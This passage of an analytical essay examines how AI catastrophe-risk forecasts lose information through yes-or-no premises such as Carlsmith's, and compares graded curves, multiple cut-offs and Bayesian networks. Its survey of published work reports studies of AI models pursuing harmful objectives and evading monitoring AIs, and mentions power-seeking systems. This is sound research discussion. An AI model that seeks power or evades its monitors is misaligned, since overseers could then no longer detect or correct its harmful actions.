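Averaging over lines is easiest to justify when the wording is unclear but somebody could clear it up. The person who wrote "agentic planner" may have had level 4 in mind without saying so, or a panel may be due to decide whether the premise came true. In both cases the position of the line is an ordinary unknown fact, and a forecaster can give it probabilities without choosing a theory of vagueness. If a panel's standards might rise as systems improve, the position of the line depends on the level reached, and the forecaster needs the probability that the panel would say "yes" at each level.

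Sometimes the definition doesn't cover a case and there is nobody to ask. Wright (2006), in *Vagueness-related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*, illustrates this with an invented word, "schmall". People under five foot six are schmall, people over six feet aren't, and the definition covers nobody else. If Tim is five foot ten, it would be odd to investigate which side of the line he is really on. A forecaster can still give him a weight between 0 and 1 to divide up a total, but that weight isn't the chance of discovering that he is schmall.

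When a premise specifies its cut-off, the forecaster has no other cut-offs to average over, so the probability of "level 4 or above" stays at 40%. In the river example, averaging the 30% for four metres and the 10% for five metres would make sense for a warning of a "major flood" that could equally well mean either height, but it would be a mistake for a premise that specifies four metres.

### Why vague credences can't go into a chain

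On Schiffer's view, someone can half-believe that one coin is shiny, half-believe that the other is old, and half-believe that both claims are true. Wright says such credences don't have to "multiply down".

The chain rule works for probabilities because the 30% chance of a high river is a share of the possible springs, and the levee's 20% is a fifth of that share. Schiffer's vagueness-related belief isn't a share of possible futures. When Ann half-believes that level 3 systems are agentic planners, all of her futures contain the same level 3 systems, and she hesitates only over whether the term applies to them. If she multiplies her 50% by the 4% risk, she reports a risk of 2%, half the original figure, because of that hesitation.

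Multiplying by a degree of truth is harmless if the forecaster keeps the remainder, because it then only divides up the total. Ann can put two of her four percentage points inside the premise and two outside. If she adds a second borderline premise, such as "they are strategically aware", the share inside both might be half or a quarter, depending on the theory of degrees of truth. That puts between one and two points inside both premises, and her total is still 4%. A list of premises leaves out the remainder, so each borderline premise can lower the reported risk without lowering the actual risk.

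Schiffer hasn't supplied a replacement for the chain rule that works in general. His basic law is that the standard and vagueness-related degrees of belief in a claim and in its negation must add up to 1. MacFarlane applied Schiffer's rules for combining claims to a man who may be bald and a woman who may be tall, and the four degrees of belief for "he is bald and she is tall" added up to 0.97. Schiffer revised the rules, but MacFarlane's *Reply to Schiffer* gives a case in which the total under the new rules is 0.95.

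A forecaster who accepts Schiffer's view can still estimate the risk by leaving the vague word out of the calculation. The probabilities of the five levels and the risks at each level are all standard partial beliefs, so the forecaster can multiply each level's probability by the risk at that level and add the results, which gives 8.9%.

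## Estimates that keep more of the information

The forecaster in the five-level example reaches 8.9% by making nine judgements, of which four are probabilities and five are risks. The fifth probability follows from the other four because they must sum to 100%. A yes-or-no premise at level 4 takes only two judgements, the pass probability and the conditional risk, but multiplying them gives 7.5%. Four methods recover some or all of the difference, and they require very different amounts of effort.

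### Reporting the risk below the cut-off

The simplest fix is to keep the premise and add one number, the risk from futures that fail it. Instead of reporting only 7.5%, the forecaster reports the cut-off (level 4), the probability of meeting it (40%), the conditional risk (18.75%) and the 1.4 percentage points from the other futures. The total is again 8.9%, and readers who would have chosen a different cut-off can see which one the forecaster used.

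Carlsmith came close to this when he added one or two percentage points for power-seeking outside his six premises. If all of that came from the 35% of futures in which APS systems aren't feasible, the risk in those futures would be about 3% to 6%, not far below the 7.9% he implied for the rest. His implied figure must be lower, because the addition also covers futures in which a later premise fails. If he had reported the parts separately, readers could have asked why he assigned that level of risk to systems below his threshold.

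The 18.75% is still an average over levels 4 and 5, so the estimate would still leave out the effect of a treaty that kept every system at level 4 and change too little after news of faster progress.

### Adding a second cut-off

Repeating the report with the cut-off at level 5 gives a pass probability of 15%, a conditional risk of 30% and 4.4 points of risk below the cut-off. Moving the cut-off can't change the total risk, so both reports should add up to 8.9%. The difference between them is level 4, which has 25% of the probability and 3.0 points of the risk. The treaty's effect is now visible, because it moves 15 points of probability from a group with a 30% risk to one with a 12% risk.

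Using cut-offs at both level 4 and level 5 keeps 98% of the variance in risk, compared with 67% for level 4 alone. It also reduces the error from averaging later premises. If the forecaster multiplies the average chance that planners seek power by the average chance that people fail to stop them, separately in each of the three groups, the total is 8.6%, compared with 8.2% with one cut-off at level 4.

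But the benefit of a second cut-off depends on where it is placed. Cut-offs at levels 3 and 4 keep only 69% of the variance, because they separate levels that differ little in risk and leave levels 4 and 5 together. A second cut-off helps most when it splits the group whose members differ most in risk, so the forecaster needs at least a rough idea of the risk curve. The forecaster can, for example, ask how much more worrying a system would be if it went far past the first cut-off than if it just reached it.

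### Replacing the premise with a curve

A forecaster who wants to keep all the levels can drop the yes-or-no premise and work as follows:

1. Choose a measure of the property and divide it into about five levels. For planning depth, this might be the 80% time horizon, divided at an hour, a day, a week and a month of human work.
2. Estimate the probability that the deepest planners will be at each level by a chosen date.
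3. For each level, suppose that the deepest planners are there, and estimate every later premise given that level and the premises before it.
4. Multiply the numbers within each level, then add the results for all the levels.

With two later premises, this method takes 14 judgements and gives the full 8.9%. If planding depth replaced the whole of Carlsmith's first premise, his list would need 29 judgements instead of six: four for the distribution and five for each of the five later premises. Estimating the risk at each level directly would need only nine, but wouldn't show which premise the forecaster doubts.

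The forecaster can save even more work by estimating the risk at only two levels and filling in the rest with a formula, but then the formula can matter more than the estimates. Suppose the forecaster gives 1% at level 2 and 30% at level 5. A straight line between them puts levels 3 and 4 at about 11% and 20%, for a total of 13.0% if level 1 has no risk. If the odds of catastrophe instead rise by the same factor, about 3.5, at each level, levels 3 and 4 have risks of 3.4% and 10.9%, and the total is 8.5%.

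The closest published procedure is in SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Murray, Barrett and colleagues divide a harmful event into steps and choose a benchmark relevant to each. They rank the benchmark's tasks by difficulty, pick about five, and ask experts how likely the step would be to succeed if a given task were the hardest an AI could do. An AI counts as able to do a task if it succeeds more than nine times in ten. Setting this threshold avoids the ambiguity that let GPT-5's planning depth be either half a minute or more than two hours. The experts give a best guess and a plausible range, discuss their answers, and revise them.

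Murray and colleagues report that one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from experts with a rare combination of skills. They also warn against dividing steps too finely. Narrow steps are easier to estimate, but experts may imagine different mechanisms for each, and the combined numbers may then not correspond to any coherent scenario. Splitting a premise about agency into many smaller ones carries the same risk.

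### Several properties at once

The number of estimates grows quickly when risk depends on more than one property. Five levels each of capability, planning depth and strategic awareness make 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 cells, and each cell needs a probability and a risk. Estimating the three properties separately isn't enough, because they are correlated and their effects may depend on one another. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) criticizes AI companies' capability thresholds for this reason, since they usually don't assess combinations such as one capability at x% with another at y%.

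| Method | Judgements about probability | Judgements about risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five levels each, every cell | 124 | 125 | 249 |
| Three levels each, every cell | 26 | 27 | 53 |
| Two levels each, every cell | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Five levels each, with formulas | 15 | 4 | 19 |

Giving each property two levels means using a single cut-off for each. Carlsmith's APS label uses three such cut-offs, which create eight combinations, but it covers only the one in which a system passes all three. Estimating the risk for the other seven would at least show how much risk the forecaster sees in a system that plans superbly but falls just short on strategic awareness.

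The last row keeps all five levels but replaces most of the judgements with assumptions. The forecaster gives a separate distribution for each property (four numbers each) and three correlations, then assumes that the properties follow a joint normal distribution. For the risk, the formula could be

log(r / (1 − r)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃

Here r is the risk, each x is the level of a property, and each b is how much that property matters. This formula lets a high level of one property make up for a low level of another, however low. Someone who thinks a system with no strategic awareness can't seek power would need a different formula.

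### Published models with graded variables

Carlsmith's low and high values for the six credences gave a range of about 1% to 40%, so the geometric mean of the credences was about 46% at the low end and 86% at the high end. He also tried drawing each credence at random from a range, which narrowed the spread somewhat, but he noted that this method missed certain correlations.

If six credences are independent and each has a one-in-ten chance of being high, all six will be high in one simulation run in a million, compared with one run in ten if a single cause makes them all high. Planning depth could be such a cause. A simulation could draw one level of planning depth per run and use it for every premise, like the shared failure rate of the two pumps. Carlsmith's range shows how uncertain he was about the credences, but not how much of that uncertainty came from agency.

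In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack as Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables that feed into it. Each network starts with an AI's benchmark level, entered as a single value or a distribution. The number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage all depend on this shared level. In seven of the nine models, expected yearly damage was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI, and significantly higher still with an AI able to do every benchmark task.

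For the model of ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, each of nine experts had to make 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels, with a range and reasons for each, and then repeat the process after a discussion. Murray and colleagues also had an AI model play five experts. The human experts' estimates implied much larger increases in total risk than the AI model's did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which seems right given that gap.

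These networks cover misuse by people. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead study loss of control in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They scored 13 models on 13 aspects of behaviour and grouped the scores into three factors: misaligned motives, the capability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. Multiplying the three factors gives an overall score, with no cut-off on any of them. They then ran the models through 400 simulated cases and counted a failure only if the model achieved a harmful objective and a monitoring AI missed it.

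The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84, so the score accounts for about 71% of the variation between models. For individual models in individual scenarios, the correlation was 0.57, or about a third of the variation. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since replaced, had similar capability, but Gemini failed more often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to monitoring evasion. A single cut-off on capability would have put the two in the same category. But the score isn't a probability of catastrophe. Each scenario also combined one aspect from each of the three factors, so the test had much the same structure as the score it was meant to check.

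*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) calculates the probability of catastrophe from a graded capability variable, without converting it into a yes-or-no premise. Capability, F, runs from 0, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the danger per unit of capability is proportional to e^(κF), where κ = 2 ln 3. The danger accumulated up to F is therefore proportional to 9^F − 1. This expression equals 2 at F = 0.5 and 8 at F = 1, so three quarters of the danger accumulates in the upper half of the range. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the accumulated danger. Gan sets H at 1.386, which gives a probability of 75%.

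Halfway to level 1, H is a quarter of its value at level 1, and the probability is about 29%. The model counts only the danger on the way to level 1, so an estimate that began with the premise "AI that dominates top experts will exist" would leave out the whole 75%.

The model can also compare policies that look the same under a yes-or-no premise. In one policy, a company puts all its computing power into safety research for a year, then develops AI along the original path. Capability still reaches 1, but the probability of catastrophe falls to 8%, even if safety research is only 0.69 times as productive as the main scenario assumes. Gan took the 75% and the other main inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgements and says they are not estimates. Gan also reran the scenario at 25%, 10% and 5%. The exponential curve is an assumption too, and defining the two ends of the scale doesn't show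 how to recognise a system at 0.4.

### Forecasting the outcome directly

A direct forecast of catastrophe needs no cut-off, so it loses no information by applying one. But Carlsmith's warning about very short lists of premises applies to it too. Forecasters can address this by forecasting the outcome first, then estimating the premises and looking for the reason if the totals differ. This check requires a second estimate, and it is useless if the two aren't separate, as with the superforecasters who seem to have multiplied their premises to get their forecasts.

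A direct forecast doesn't show how the probability should change when AI systems start to plan more deeply. Forecasters can show this by estimating the outcome's probability at stated levels of ability. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the yearly risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants expected AI to do this only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025. The experts had already estimated the risk in that case, so nobody had to start a new estimate.

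Anyone who accepted both medians could give AI at most a 20% chance of passing the test in time, because 20% × 1.5% already accounts for the whole 0.3%.

"Matches the best team" is still a cut-off, so a model that far exceeds the team gets the same 1.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute came closer to a curve by asking about AI that enables 10% or 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus. At 50%, the median risk was 1.25%, but fell to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from bypassing safeguards and DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the effect of a change in ability. If AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make such viruses, and also to plan attacks, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Both abilities change at once, so the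 figures don't show how much each contributes.

### Objections to curves

An invented curve can look more precise than it is. The same two estimates gave either 8.5% or 13.0%, depending on an arbitrary choice of formula. This is a good reason to report ranges and try several curves, but a weaker reason to return to a single conditional risk, which rests on the same guesses.

The lack of a suitable measure is a more serious objection. In the example, just over half the risk comes from level 5, so if the test stops working at level 4, the forecaster has to guess about the level that matters most. METR's tasks had a similar limit and stopped giving reliable results above 16 hours. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only weak support for loss-of-control scenarios in existing tests, and attributes this to immature evaluation methods,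 not to low risk. Adding people's defences to the model requires another measure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the danger as the gap between AI's capability and society's capacity to control it, but subtracting one from the other makes sense only if both are measured on the same scale.

A yes-or-no premise is also easier to argue about. A critic can read six credences in a minute and pick the one that seems wrong, but the disagreement that the premises were meant to reveal may be hard to find in a table of 29 numbers. A yes-or-no premise is easier to check too, but only if its cut-off is stated. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that many companies' thresholds depend on undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant". They recommend Bayesian networks, but acknowledge that these need regular upkeep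 and are hard to validate, and that networks built from success-or-failure steps can omit partial successes.

### When one cut-off is the better choice

A single yes-or-no premise is better when there is good reason to think that risk jumps at a known level of the property and is roughly flat on either side. It is also better when almost all the probability is at one level, as it may be for a forecast about next month.

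A yes-or-no premise can also be better when the rest of the estimate is very uncertain. In the example, the cut-off at level 4 lowers the answer from 8.9% to 7.5%, a small error compared with the estimate's range of 1% to 40%. Someone with a week to work on the estimate would probably learn more by studying whether alignment is hard than by dividing planning depth into levels. If the only question is whether the risk exceeds a regulator's limit of 1%, both answers lead to the same decision. These reasons don't apply to a forecaster comparing policies that change how far past the cut-off AI goes.

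Contracts, treaties and forecasting tournaments need a premise that somebody can declare true or false on a given day. A precise cut-off works for this even if the risk is almost the same just above and just below it, and the forecaster can still estimate the risk from the full range of levels.
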